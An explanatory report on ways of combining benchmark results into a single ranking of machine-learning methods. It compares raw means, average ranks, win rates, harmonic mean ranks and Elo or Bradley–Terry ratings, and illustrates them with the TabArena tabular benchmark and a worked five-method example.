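# Combining results from many benchmark problems into one ranking of machine-learning methods: Elo ratings, normalised scores and average ranks

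## The table of results and why it cannot simply be averaged

Machine-learning researchers compare a new method with its rivals on many benchmark problems, because a method that does well on one may do badly on another. The experiments produce a table of scores, which the researchers then reduce to a single ranking. The way they do this can change which method comes first. Three common ways are to average each method's rank over the problems, to fit Elo ratings (the rating system used in chess) to pairwise wins, and to rescale the scores on each problem so that the best method gets 1 and the median method gets 0.

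Most of the field makes the same reduction. Reinforcement-learning researchers have one score per agent and game, and each game has its own scoring system. Forecasters have one error per collection of time series. The GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmarks rank language models on a set of tasks, but the measures are not comparable from task to task, as Alicja Gosiewska, Katarzyna Woźnica and Przemysław Biecek point out in AIhub's *Rethinking benchmark systems for machine learning* (2020).

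### From experiments to one table

Start with a single method and a single dataset. The researcher divides the rows into a training part and a test part, trains the method on the first and measures its error on the second. One such split can be lucky, so careful studies repeat the exercise on several splits and average. If method m has error e(m, d, s) on split s of dataset d, and the dataset has S splits, the study records

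err(m, d) = [e(m, d, 1) + e(m, d, 2) + … + e(m, d, S)] / S

With the methods as rows and the datasets as columns, these averages make up the results table. All three recipes need only this table.

The main real example in this report is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tabular prediction, the task of predicting one column of a table from the others. The team checked by hand 1,053 datasets used in 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They excluded duplicates, artificial data, image data stored as tables, datasets with fewer than 500 training rows, datasets with licence problems, and every problem for which a random split into training and test data is inappropriate, for instance because the real task is to predict later rows from earlier ones. Of the 51 datasets, 30 are for binary classification (predicting a yes-or-no answer), 8 for classification into one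 of several classes, and 13 for regression (predicting a number).

They split each dataset by three-fold cross-validation, which cuts the rows into three parts and uses each part once as the test set. On datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows, they repeated this with ten different cuts, for 30 splits. On larger datasets, where chance matters less, they used three cuts, for 9 splits.

The rows of the table are a little less obvious. TabArena covers 16 models. Among them are gradient-boosted trees such as CatBoost and LightGBM, neural networks such as TabM and RealMLP, and "foundation models" such as TabPFNv2, which arrive already trained on other tables. Two simple baselines, a linear model and k-nearest neighbours, complete the set. Most models appear three times:

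- in default form, with the settings they ship with;
- in tuned form, where the benchmark tries the default and 200 random settings and keeps the one that does best on validation data;
- in tuned-and-ensembled form, where the benchmark combines the predictions of several of those settings with weights.

Two of the foundation models, TabICL and TabDPT, have only a default entry, so the table has 44 rows. CatBoost has three of them, so pairwise comparisons match its entries against each other as well as against those of other methods.

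Some cells of the table are also empty. TabPFNv2 accepts at most 10,000 training rows and could run on only 33 of the datasets. TabICL does not do regression and could run on only 36. For the full leaderboard, Erickson and colleagues filled each empty cell with the error of a default random forest, an older tree method that they considered weak but not unreasonably so. Because of this imputation, some rows include errors from a random forest instead of the method named at the start of the row.

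The study trained about 25 million model instances, which took roughly 15 years of computing time. According to the project's code repository, AutoGluon's *TabArena*, the raw output for one type of method often takes up 100 gigabytes. This is reduced to less than one megabyte of test errors per type, and the finished leaderboard for all methods also takes up less than one megabyte.

TabArena is a "living" benchmark whose maintainers were still updating the leaderboard in August 2026. Its first version covers only data for which a random split is fair. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces a successor, BeyondArena, which adds problems where the rows are ordered in time or fall into groups.

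### Three kinds of error

All errors in TabArena's table follow the rule that lower is better. They are otherwise three different kinds of number.

For binary classification the error is 1 minus ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). ROC AUC is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so the error is the share of such pairs that the method puts in the wrong order. A perfect method has an error of 0, and random guessing gives 0.5. Pavão, in *How to judge a competition*, recommends AUC over plain accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other, because a method can then be very accurate while getting most of the rare cases wrong.

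With more than two classes, the error is log-loss, the average over test rows of −ln p, where p is the probability the method gave to the true class. A method that spreads its probability evenly over K classes scores ln K, which is 1.10 for three classes and 2.08 for eight. Log-loss has no upper limit, because a confident wrong answer can add any amount to the error. On SDSS17, a three-class dataset from a sky survey, k-nearest neighbours with default settings scored 1.155, worse than an even spread, while default XGBoost scored 0.074.

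Regression uses the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and truth across the rows. RMSE is in the units of whatever the method predicts, and those units can be anything. Two of TabArena's datasets concern house prices, but good methods have an RMSE of about 8,000 on one, miami_housing, and about 0.2 on the other, houses.

### Five methods on five datasets

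A small example shows the problem with averaging along the rows. In it, five methods, A to E, are tested on five datasets. D1 to D4 are binary classification problems with 1 minus AUC as the error, and D5 is a regression problem with RMSE as the error.

| Method | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 200 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 300 |
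| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 210 |
| D | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 220 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 190 |

A is second on every dataset. B wins D1 and D2 with little more than half of A's error, but is last on the other three. C narrowly wins D3 and is third on the others. D wins D4 and is third or lower on the others. E wins D5, is fifth on D1, and is fourth on the other three.

The row means are 38.19 for E, 40.15 for A, 42.16 for C, 44.18 for D and 60.16 for B. E comes first, although it lost to at least three of its four rivals on four of the five datasets. The order E, A, C, D, B is the order of the D5 column, and the other columns could not change it because their gaps are too small. The largest gap between any two methods is 0.20 on D1, 0.20 on D2, and 0.11 on each of D3 and D4, or 0.62 in total, while the smallest gap on D5 is 10.

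One might say that D5 is just a very important dataset. But its weight comes from the unit. Suppose D5 is about prices in dollars, and someone records the same prices in thousands of dollars, so that A's error becomes 0.200 and B's 0.300:

| Method | Mean, D5 in dollars | Mean, D5 in thousands | Mean of D1 to D4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40.152 | 0.192 | 0.190 |
| B | 60.160 | 0.220 | 0.200 |
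| C | 42.160 | 0.202 | 0.200 |
| D | 44.184 | 0.228 | 0.230 |
| E | 38.192 | 0.230 | 0.240 |

E is now last, but it would be second if the prices were in hundreds of dollars. The predictions are the same in every case. E overtakes A when its 10-dollar lead on D5, expressed in the chosen unit, exceeds A's combined lead of 0.20 on the other four datasets. Whoever wrote down the prices therefore unintentionally decided which of the two ranks higher.

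Averaging TabArena's real table would cause the same problem. In the per-dataset results of Erickson and colleagues, the default Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a tree-based model that people can inspect piece by piece, has a lower error than the default random forest on at least 33 of the 51 datasets. But on miami_housing, the EBM has an RMSE of 10,420 and the forest 9,676, a difference of 744. The EBM's error is 340 lower on a dataset of insurance expenses and 68 higher on one about diamonds, and the differences on the remaining datasets are too small to matter. A raw mean would therefore favour the random forest, essentially because of miami_housing.

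### Why a common unit is not enough

Using an error measure without units removes the worst of the trouble. For regression problems with large target values, Pavão suggests R-squared, the share of the target's variance that the method explains, which can be compared across tasks. A subtler problem remains, because datasets also differ in how far apart good and bad methods score.

Gaps between methods can differ in size across datasets even when the metric is the same. Two of TabArena's binary datasets, both scored by AUC, show this. On Amazon_employee_access, default CatBoost reaches 0.882 and the next best default entries 0.854, a lead of 0.028. On APSFailure, a dataset of truck faults, the default random forest reaches 0.990, so even a perfect method could beat it by only 0.010. A mean over the two columns therefore mostly reflects differences between methods on the Amazon data.

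Using relative differences, so that a small gap near perfection counts for more, does not settle how to compare gaps across problems. AIhub's article illustrates this with two contests on the competition site Kaggle, one on fraud detection and one on marketing. In both, about 0.00008 of AUC separated the second and third teams, so the gaps are about equal in absolute terms. But the AUC was about 0.97 in the fraud contest and about 0.81 in the marketing one, so the gap is 0.26% of the remaining error in the first and only 0.04% in the second, which makes the fraud gap larger. The marketing gap is larger, however, when each is measured against the gap between first and second place, which was 0.000415 in the fraud contest and 0.00018 in the marketing one.

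Gosiewska, Woźnica and Biecek conclude that AUC is useful for ordering models but that differences in AUC have no interpretation. That may be too strong within a single dataset, where a difference in AUC is a difference in the share of wrongly ordered pairs, but it seems right between datasets. Combining the columns therefore requires some way of making them comparable, and each way amounts to a set of weights on the datasets. Average ranks and Elo ratings discard the size of the gaps and keep only which method did better, while normalised scores keep the gaps but scale them using the results themselves.

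### What a reader may want from the ordering

How much these choices matter depends on what the ordering is for, and people consult leaderboards for at least three purposes.

Some people want **a safe default**. A company that will apply one method to hundreds of problems, without checking alternatives on each, needs a method that seldom does badly. In the example, that method is A, which never ranks below second.

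Others want **the best chance of top performance on a new problem**. Someone entering a contest, or anyone with time to try several methods and keep the best, loses little when one fails, because they will see the failure on the validation data. For this person, B is the most interesting method in the table because it is first on two of the five datasets, while A is never first. Erickson and colleagues partly agree with this view, as they consider a new model worth publishing if it significantly outperforms the others on even one dataset, whether or not it leads on average.

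The third purpose is to learn **how much more error** a method has than the best one available. A team with a working system needs this to decide whether switching is worth the trouble, and ranks don't show it. A ranks second on both D1 and D3, but its error of 0.18 on D1 is 0.08 higher than the best method's, while its error of 0.20 on D3 is only 0.01 higher.

Makers of ranking software draw similar distinctions. evaluma's documentation page *Distance from the Best* describes ranking models by their typical score, by how often they win head-to-head, and by how far they are from the best. These only partly match the three purposes, because a method that often wins head-to-head may have little chance of coming first. A, for example, beats three of its four rivals on every dataset but never comes first.

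## Average ranks and win rates

To compute average ranks, a researcher sorts the methods by error on each dataset, ranks them from 1 for the best, and averages each method's ranks over the datasets. Only the order of the methods on each dataset matters, so the result is the same whether house prices are in dollars or in thousands of dollars.

### Ranks and shared ranks

The best method on a dataset gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. Tied methods each get the mean of the ranks they would otherwise fill, so two methods tied for second and third place get 2.5 each. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) ranks four versions of the decision-tree learner C4.5 on 14 datasets. All four reach a perfect AUC of 1.000 on the mushroom dataset, so each gets 2.5, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

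Imputation also produces ties. TabPFNv2 could not run on 18 of TabArena's 51 datasets, and on those its default, tuned and ensembled entries all have the default random forest's error. At least four entries therefore tie on each of these datasets.

If r(m, d) is the rank of method m on dataset d, and there are N datasets, then

average rank(m) = [r(m, 1) + r(m, 2) + … + r(m, N)] / N

For the five methods of the example:

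| Method | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | Average rank | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 75% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 40% |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 40% |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.6 | 35% |

E had the best raw mean when D5 was measured in dollars, but it has the worst average rank. B and D tie with an average rank of 3.4, although B always ranks first or last and D takes four different ranks.

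### Win rate and Borda count

The last column gives the share of head-to-head comparisons that each method wins. A beats three of its four rivals on each of the five datasets, so it wins 15 comparisons out of 20. Win rate always puts the methods in the same order as average rank, because each number can be calculated from the other.

To see why, take one method on one dataset, with M methods in the pool. Suppose it beats W of its M − 1 rivals, loses to L of them and ties with T. The tied group, including the method itself, takes up positions L + 1 to L + T + 1. The mean of these positions is

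rank = 1 + L + T/2

With ties counting half, the method's win rate on this dataset is w = (W + T/2) / (M − 1). Since W + L + T = M − 1, the remaining share of the comparisons is 1 − w = (L + T/2) / (M − 1). Substituting this into the formula for the rank gives 1 + (M − 1)(1 − w), and averaging over the datasets gives

average rank = 1 + (M − 1)(1 − win rate)

For A this is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) describe the win rate in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, as the probability that a method has a lower error than a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task.

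The win rate is often easier to interpret than the average rank, which means little unless you know how many methods were compared. Tuned and ensembled RealMLP has the best average rank on TabArena's full leaderboard, 8.5. With 44 entries, that means it wins about 83% of its comparisons.

Voting theorists call the same scheme the Borda count, after the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in 1770. Each voter ranks M candidates, and a candidate receives M − 1 points for a first place, M − 2 for a second, down to 0 for a last place. If the datasets are the voters and the methods are the candidates, a method's points on a dataset are M minus its rank, which is also the number of methods it beats. Summed over the datasets, A has 15 points, C has 12, B and D have 8 each, and E has 7. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, note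 that MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into vectors, uses the Borda count directly, while the mean win rate is common elsewhere. The Borda count, mean win rate and average rank all put the methods in the same order, provided that every method has a result on every dataset.

### The case for ranks

Machine learning adopted average ranks largely from Demšar, although Brazdil and Soares had already used them to compare classification algorithms in 2000. Demšar was mainly interested in significance tests based on the ranks, but his objections to averaging raw scores apply to any leaderboard. He objected that the scores lack a common unit, and that an average lets one excellent result make up for bad results everywhere else, or one total failure outweigh fair results on most datasets. He thought people generally prefer methods that behave well on as many problems as possible, which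 is close to what someone looking for a safe default wants.

Ranks avoid both problems. They have no units, and every dataset uses the same set of ranks, so no dataset can dominate the average just because its errors are large. B's error on D5 could rise from 300 to 30,000 and its rank would still be 5. A single dataset can move a method's average rank by at most (M − 1)/N places, which is 0.8 in the example and about 0.84 in TabArena. This limit matters most for log-loss, which can grow without bound.

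Gordienko and colleagues found that win rates are also hard to rig. They imagined a developer who secretly includes some of the benchmark's datasets in a model's training data, and assumed that the model then comes first on each of those datasets. For every model on a leaderboard, they computed how many datasets the developer would need to include to put that model on top.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 language tasks with results for 4,507 models, the median model needs 22 tasks if the leaderboard uses win rates and 13 if it uses mean scores. On the exam benchmark MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the figures are 44.5 and 16. Part of the reason must be that win rates count a narrow first place on a task the same as a spectacular one. That can't be the whole reason, because pairwise majority, which ranks one model above another if it does better on most tasks, also ignores the size of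 the lead, yet its median on BIG-Bench Hard is only 12.

### What ranks leave out

The price of this robustness is that all gaps between neighbouring methods count the same. On D1, B's error is 0.10 and A's is 0.18, a reduction of almost half, and this earns B one place. If A's error had been 0.1001, B would still have been one place ahead. Shchur and colleagues list this insensitivity as a limitation of the win rate, and for that reason report a second score based on the size of the errors. (They also note that win rates change when someone adds a method to the pool.)

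Demšar's C4.5 results show that a tiny difference in AUC can affect ranks as much as a much larger one. On the voting dataset, two versions have the same printed AUC, 0.975, but rank 2 and 3, presumably because of decimals that the table leaves out. On the lymphography dataset, tuning one parameter raises the AUC from 0.775 to 0.838, which also improves the rank by one place. The best version has an average rank of 1.964 and the next best 2.000, a total difference of half a place over 14 datasets.

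Average ranks can also be criticised for giving a gain the same weight wherever in the ranking it occurs. Moving from rank 20 to rank 10 on one dataset improves a method's average rank as much as gaining one place on each of ten datasets. Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, points out that the gap between first and fifth place counts the same as the gap between 21st and 25th, although the gap at the top often reflects real superiority and the lower one is typically negligible when many methods are compared.

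I think how much this matters depends on the reader. Someone choosing a safe default has good reason to care whether a method finishes 20th or 40th on the datasets where it does badly, but someone who will try several methods and keep the best one doesn't, because either rank makes the method useless to them on that dataset.

### Harmonic mean rank and first places

For that second reader, Erickson and colleagues also report the harmonic mean rank, which averages the reciprocals of the ranks and then inverts the result:

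harmonic mean rank(m) = N / [1/r(m, 1) + 1/r(m, 2) + … + 1/r(m, N)]

A first place adds 1 to the sum in brackets, a second place 0.5 and a tenth place 0.1. Moving from second to first therefore adds 0.5, while moving from 20th to 10th adds only 0.05. With average ranks, by contrast, moving from 20th to 10th counts ten times as much as moving from second to first.

The change swaps the top two methods in the example, putting B ahead of A. B's reciprocal ranks are 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 2.6, so its harmonic mean rank is 5/2.6 = 1.92. A's five reciprocal ranks are all 0.5, which sum to 2.5, so its harmonic mean rank is 5/2.5 = 2.00.

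| Method | Average rank | Harmonic mean rank | First places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| B | 3.4 | 1.92 | 2 |
| C | 2.6 | 2.14 | 1 |
| D | 3.4 | 2.46 | 1 |
| E | 3.6 | 2.56 | 1 |

Erickson and colleagues prefer a method that is sometimes very good and sometimes very bad to one that is always mediocre, because the first is more likely to be useful when combined with other methods. The count of first places, in the last column, is the extreme form of this preference, and it ranks A last.

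TabArena has a real example of this. TabPFNv2, tuned and ensembled, is the best of the 44 entries on 11 datasets, more than any other entry, while RealMLP, also tuned and ensembled, is the best on only one. RealMLP still has the better average rank, 8.5 against 14.9, but TabPFNv2 is ahead on harmonic mean rank, 3.1 against 4.9.

Imputation explains some of this. On the 18 datasets where TabPFNv2 is given the random forest's error, it ranks far down the table. These ranks count in full towards its average rank but have little effect on its harmonic mean rank. A harmonic mean rank of 3.1 over 51 datasets means that the reciprocals of its ranks sum to about 16.5. First places contribute 11 of this, while 18 ranks of about 30 contribute only 0.6.

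These schemes also have counterparts in voting theory. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applies a range of voting rules to benchmarks. Counting first places is the plurality rule, familiar from ordinary elections. The Dowdall rule gives 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. A method's Dowdall score is the sum of its reciprocal ranks, which gives the same order as harmonic mean rank.

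Recomputing the GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards with voting rules changed the rank of the human baseline. On GLUE, humans ranked 15th of 30 by mean score but second under the plurality and Dowdall rules, because they did best on several tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On SuperGLUE, both rules put humans first, whereas the Borda count kept the same winner as the mean score.

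Plurality can leave many systems tied, which makes it a weak way to order a whole leaderboard. On GLUE it left 25 of the 30 systems tied with at least one other, because most systems never come first or do so about equally often. The Dowdall rule left no ties.

### Which method is most likely to win next?

Painsky starts from a more definite question than "which method is best?". Given the rankings on the datasets so far, what is the probability that each method will come first on a new one? The standard estimate is the share of datasets on which the method has come first. With few datasets this share is noisy, and Painsky argues that second and third places contain information about who will win next time. His estimate is

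P(m wins) = [w1 × first places + w2 × second places + w3 × third places + …] / N

where the weights w1, w2, w3 and so on are not negative and sum to 1. Setting w1 to 1 gives back the share of first places. The harder part is choosing the weights, and Painsky offers two ways of doing it.

The cautious way to choose the weights is to fix them in advance so that they limit the worst-case error. If only first and second places count, Painsky's bound on the error is smallest when the weight on first places is w1 = 1 − 1/(2N + 2), where N is the number of datasets. This gives 0.917 for five datasets and 0.990 for 51. The weight on second places is so small because, in the worst case, one method always comes second while the others share the wins, and counting its second places would be a mistake. Painsky considers this pattern highly unlikely in practice.

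The other way is to learn the weights from the data. For each candidate set of weights, this procedure leaves out each dataset in turn, estimates the probabilities from the rest, and records −ln p, where p is the estimated probability for the method that won on the omitted dataset. It then chooses the weights with the lowest average −ln p. Painsky usually weights only the first three places, since later places got negligible weight, and requires that a better place never weigh less than a worse one.

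The example shows how much depends on this choice. A is exactly the method that always comes second. The table gives the estimated chance of winning on a sixth dataset from first places alone, from the cautious weights, and from weights of 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19, which Painsky's procedure learned on one of the real collections discussed below:

| Method | First places only | Cautious weights | Learned weights |
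|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 8% | 33% |
| B | 40% | 37% | 19% |
| C | 20% | 18% | 25% |
| D | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| E | 20% | 18% | 10% |

With the learned weights, A is the favourite although it has never won. This is sensible if A is a strong method that has been unlucky, since its second places are then good evidence that it can win. They are no such evidence if A is a compromise that some specialist will always beat. We can't distinguish these cases from the rankings alone.

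The weights also could not be learned from this example. E wins on D5 but does not rank in the top three on any of the other four datasets. When D5 is left out, E therefore gets a probability of 0, and the loss is infinite whatever the weights.

Painsky first tested the estimate on artificial data. He took six imaginary methods, which can finish in 720 different orders, and gave each order a probability according to one of six distributions. He then drew rankings and compared the estimates with the true chances of winning, repeating this 1,000 times. The learned weights clearly beat the count of first places, most of all when every order was equally likely, but the advantage shrank as the number of datasets grew. The result for equally likely orders is unsurprising, because each method then has a one-in-six chance of every place, unlike real methods, and its second and third places also help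 estimate its chance of winning.

The tests on real results are therefore more informative. Painsky reused three published comparisons: TabZilla, a collection of hard tabular datasets by McElfresh and colleagues; the classifiers from the Weka software library in a large study by Fernández-Delgado and colleagues; and a benchmark by Shmuel and colleagues. In each, he estimated the probabilities on some datasets and computed the average loss, −ln p, on the others, where p is the probability that the estimate gave to the actual winner. The percentages in brackets are the corresponding typical (geometric mean) values of p.

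| Comparison | Methods | Datasets | Loss, first places only | Loss, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabZilla | 19 | 36 | 1.86 (15.6%) | 1.78 (16.9%) |
| Weka classifiers | 51 | 121 | 3.34 (3.5%) | 3.32 (3.6%) |
| Shmuel and colleagues | 20 | 111 | 2.45 (8.6%) | 2.42 (8.9%) |

The learned weights do better each time, with p-values of 0.0075, 0.07 and 0.01, but the gains are small and matter most when methods are close. On TabZilla, CatBoost and XGBoost tie on first places, but XGBoost came second 16 times and CatBoost 5 times. The learned weights were almost equal there, so the estimate is close to a count of top-three finishes, and XGBoost moves ahead. In the Shmuel data, a support vector machine has the second-most first places, with 9% of the wins, but it drops out of the top three under the learned weights. The learned weights and the average rank both put AutoGluon, CatBoost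 and LightGBM in the top three.

In the Weka results, Rotation Forest had the best average rank but came first on only 14% of the datasets. Its average rank was 10.08 out of 51, which Painsky takes as a sign of how noisy the comparison is. By the identity above, though, that rank corresponds to winning 82% of head-to-head comparisons, about the same as RealMLP on TabArena.

Painsky also reports higher losses for the Borda count than for either estimate in the table, for example 2.59 on the Shmuel data. I would not count this against average ranks. On both the Weka and the Shmuel data, he lists different top methods for the Borda count and the average rank, which is impossible with complete rankings, so either the two calculations used different data or one of them contains an error. The loss also depends on how he converted Borda points into probabilities.

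## Elo ratings from pairwise wins

In the example, A's average rank is 1.4 places better than B's, but we can't tell from this alone how often A beats B. The difference between two methods' Elo ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Arpad Elo published the system in 1961 for rating chess players, and it has since spread to other sports, video games and leaderboards of language models.

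### The chess formula

Each player i has a single rating, R(i). Before a game against player j, the system computes an expected score for i:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i))/400))

A player's expected score is the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw. Players with equal ratings both have an expected score of 0.5. A player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91, or odds of 10 to 1.

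After the game, the rating moves towards the result:

new R(i) = R(i) + K × (actual score − expected score)

The actual score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. K is a constant that controls how fast ratings move, and is usually between 10 and 40 (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025, *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*). Suppose K is 32 and a player rated 1400 beats one rated 1600. The winner's expected score was 1/(1 + 10^0.5) = 0.24, so the winner gains 32 × 0.76 = 24 points. The winner's rating rises to 1424 and the loser's drops to 1576. If the favourite had won, it would have gained only 8 points and the other player would have lost 8.

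In chess the order of the games matters because players improve and decline. Datasets have no natural order, but Elo ratings still depend on the order in which the datasets are processed. If methods A and B both start at 1000 with K = 32, and B wins on datasets D1 and D2 while A wins on D3, D4 and D5, then A finishes 42 points ahead when the datasets are processed from D1 to D5. In the reverse order, A finishes only 11 points ahead.

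Gosiewska, Woźnica and Biecek (2022), in *Interpretable Meta-Score for Model Performance*, point out that machine learning can avoid this problem. A hundred chess players would need 4,950 games for everyone to meet once, which is rarely practical, so chess ratings have to be updated from whichever games take place. A hundred methods need only one run each on a dataset, because comparing their 100 errors gives the results of all 4,950 matches.

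A benchmark is therefore a tournament in which every pair of methods has one match on each dataset. The method with the lower error wins, and a tie counts as half a win. TabArena's 44 entries form 946 pairs, so its 51 datasets give 48,246 matches. These come from 2,244 average errors, one for each entry on each dataset. Because all the results are available at once, one can fit the ratings to all of them together.

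### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual model for this is older than Elo's system. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each method i a strength s(i) and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(i) − s(j))))

This is the chess formula in different units. Multiplying a strength by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, gives Elo points. Computation is easier with π(i) = e^(s(i)), because the probability that i beats j is then π(i)/(π(i) + π(j)).

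Let w(i, j) be the number of datasets on which i beats j. The likelihood, meaning the probability that the model gives to all the observed results, is the product over all ordered pairs of

[π(i) / (π(i) + π(j))]^w(i, j)

In the example, the pair A and B contributes p³(1 − p)², where p is the modelled chance that A wins, because A wins three of their five matches. The fitted strengths are those that make the whole product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to s(i) to zero gives, for every method,

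actual wins of i = sum over j of n(i, j) × P(i beats j)

where n(i, j) is the number of matches between i and j. At the best fit, each method's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

No closed formula solves these equations in general, but Zermelo found a simple iteration. Start with any positive values and repeat

new π(i) = actual wins of i / [sum over j of n(i, j) / (π(i) + π(j))]

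until nothing changes. With every π equal to 1, the first round gives A a value of 15/10 = 1.5 and E a value of 7/10 = 0.7, so A leads E by 400 × log10(1.5/0.7) = 132 points.

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same condition into another iteration:

new π(i) = [sum over j of w(i, j) × π(j) / (π(i) + π(j))] / [sum over j of w(j, i) / (π(i) + π(j))]

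When all strengths start equal, the first round divides each method's wins by its losses, which gives 15/5 = 3 for A. The table shows both iterations for the example, with E fixed at 1000 and all strengths updated at once.

| Method | Wins out of 20 | Zermelo, round 1 | Zermelo, round 2 | Newman, round 1 | Newman, round 2 | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 1132 | 1187 | 1298 | 1243 | 1249 |
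| C | 12 | 1094 | 1128 | 1178 | 1147 | 1151 |
| B | 8 | 1023 | 1030 | 1037 | 1029 | 1031 |
| D | 8 | 1023 | 1030 | 1037 | 1030 | 1031 |
| E | 7 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |

Newman proved that both iterations reach the same answer, and his was over a hundred times faster on some data. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) also describes Zermelo's algorithm as certain to converge but often slow. The difference in speed hardly matters for a leaderboard with a few dozen rows, but it matters more for the large modern uses surveyed in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), some of which compare hundreds of thousands of items.

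After one match, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to a player's strength is the actual score minus the expected score, so each Elo update is a small step towards a better fit. In *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved that exactly one set of ratings makes the expected change zero, and that this set is the maximum-likelihood fit. The updates keep fluctuating around that point, whereas the iteration converges to it.

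A best fit exists only if a chain of wins leads from every method to every other, as Newman explains. B, for example, is last on three datasets but has beaten A on two, so a chain leads from B to the top. If a sixth method F won all five datasets, no chain would lead from any other method to F. Raising F's rating would always increase the likelihood, so its rating would be infinite. Any benchmark with a single dataset and no ties has the same problem.

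Newman's remedy is to assume in advance that each method's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In effect, this gives every method one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary average opponent. If F's five rivals all had average strength, F would then have 26 wins and 1 loss, which puts it about 566 points above them. This rating gap is finite, but it depends largely on the assumption, since all we know from the data is that F has never lost.

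### Where the fit misses

A set of ratings implies a winning probability for every pair of methods. Each cell of the table shows how often the row method beats the column method in the example, followed in brackets by the probability that the ratings imply.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% (78%) | 80% (64%) | 80% (78%) | 80% (81%) |
| B | 40% (22%) | – | 40% (33%) | 40% (50%) | 40% (54%) |
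| C | 20% (36%) | 60% (67%) | – | 80% (67%) | 80% (70%) |
| D | 20% (22%) | 60% (50%) | 20% (33%) | – | 60% (54%) |
| E | 20% (19%) | 60% (46%) | 20% (30%) | 40% (46%) | – |

Each row has the right total because the fit matches every method's number of wins. For the same reason, the average ranks determine the ratings when every method has a result on every dataset. Individual entries in a row can still be far off. The ratings imply that B beats A on 22% of datasets, but it actually does on 40%. B wins 40% of its matches against every opponent because it comes either first or last. A single rating per method cannot represent this, because a higher-rated opponent must always be harder to beat.

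The misfit also affects the ranking. B loses to each of its four rivals on three out of five datasets, so a ranking by pairwise majority would put it last, but its Elo rating ties it with D and places it above E.

Five methods form ten pairs, but their ratings have only four free differences. Fang and colleagues give the general count, n − 1 free parameters for n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which for TabArena is 43 parameters for 946 pairs. The odds for the remaining pairs follow from the assumption that odds multiply. A beats E at odds of 4 to 1 and E beats B at 3 to 2, so under this assumption A should beat B at 6 to 1, but the actual odds are 3 to 2.

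For one pair of methods in TabArena, the ratings imply a higher win rate than is possible. TabPFNv2, tuned and ensembled, is rated 1414 and the default random forest 1000. The 414-point gap implies that TabPFNv2 beats the forest on 92% of datasets, or 47 of 51. But TabPFNv2 did not run on 18 of the datasets, and its imputed error there is the forest's, so the two tie. If ties count as half a win, TabPFNv2 can score at most (33 + 9)/51 = 82%.

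### The anchor and the size of a gap

The model uses only differences between strengths, so adding 100 points to every rating changes nothing. One rating therefore has to be fixed at an arbitrary value, called the anchor. If A were set to 1000 instead of E, E's rating would be 751 and every gap would stay the same. Newman sets the average strength to zero, so that π(i) becomes a method's odds of beating an average opponent. Erickson and colleagues set the default random forest to 1000. It ranks 37th of the 44 entries on the full leaderboard, so most ratings there are well above 1000.

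Ratings from different leaderboards are therefore not comparable. *TASKBRIDGE* (Choi, Lee and Yoo, 2026) reports Elo ratings, based on AUC, for 31 methods that detect anomalous rows in tables, tested on 790 datasets. The paper's own method ranks first with a rating of 1190. On TabArena, the default Explainable Boosting Machine has a rating of 1202 but ranks 30th. Based on their average ranks, the *TASKBRIDGE* paper's method wins about 75% of its comparisons and the Explainable Boosting Machine about 44%.

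Elo ratings from different leaderboards are not comparable just because the same method is fixed at the same rating in each. Erickson and colleagues also publish a leaderboard for the 33 datasets that TabPFNv2 can handle, again with the random forest at 1000. If the forest does relatively worse on those datasets than on the others, all other ratings will tend to be higher there, even if the other methods perform the same relative to one another.

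Gaps within one leaderboard do have a meaning. The table gives the implied share of wins, and the corresponding number of wins on a benchmark of 51 datasets:

| Gap in points | Higher-rated method wins | Out of 51 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 52% | 27 |
| 50 | 57% | 29 |
| 100 | 64% | 33 |
| 200 | 76% | 39 |
| 400 | 91% | 46 |
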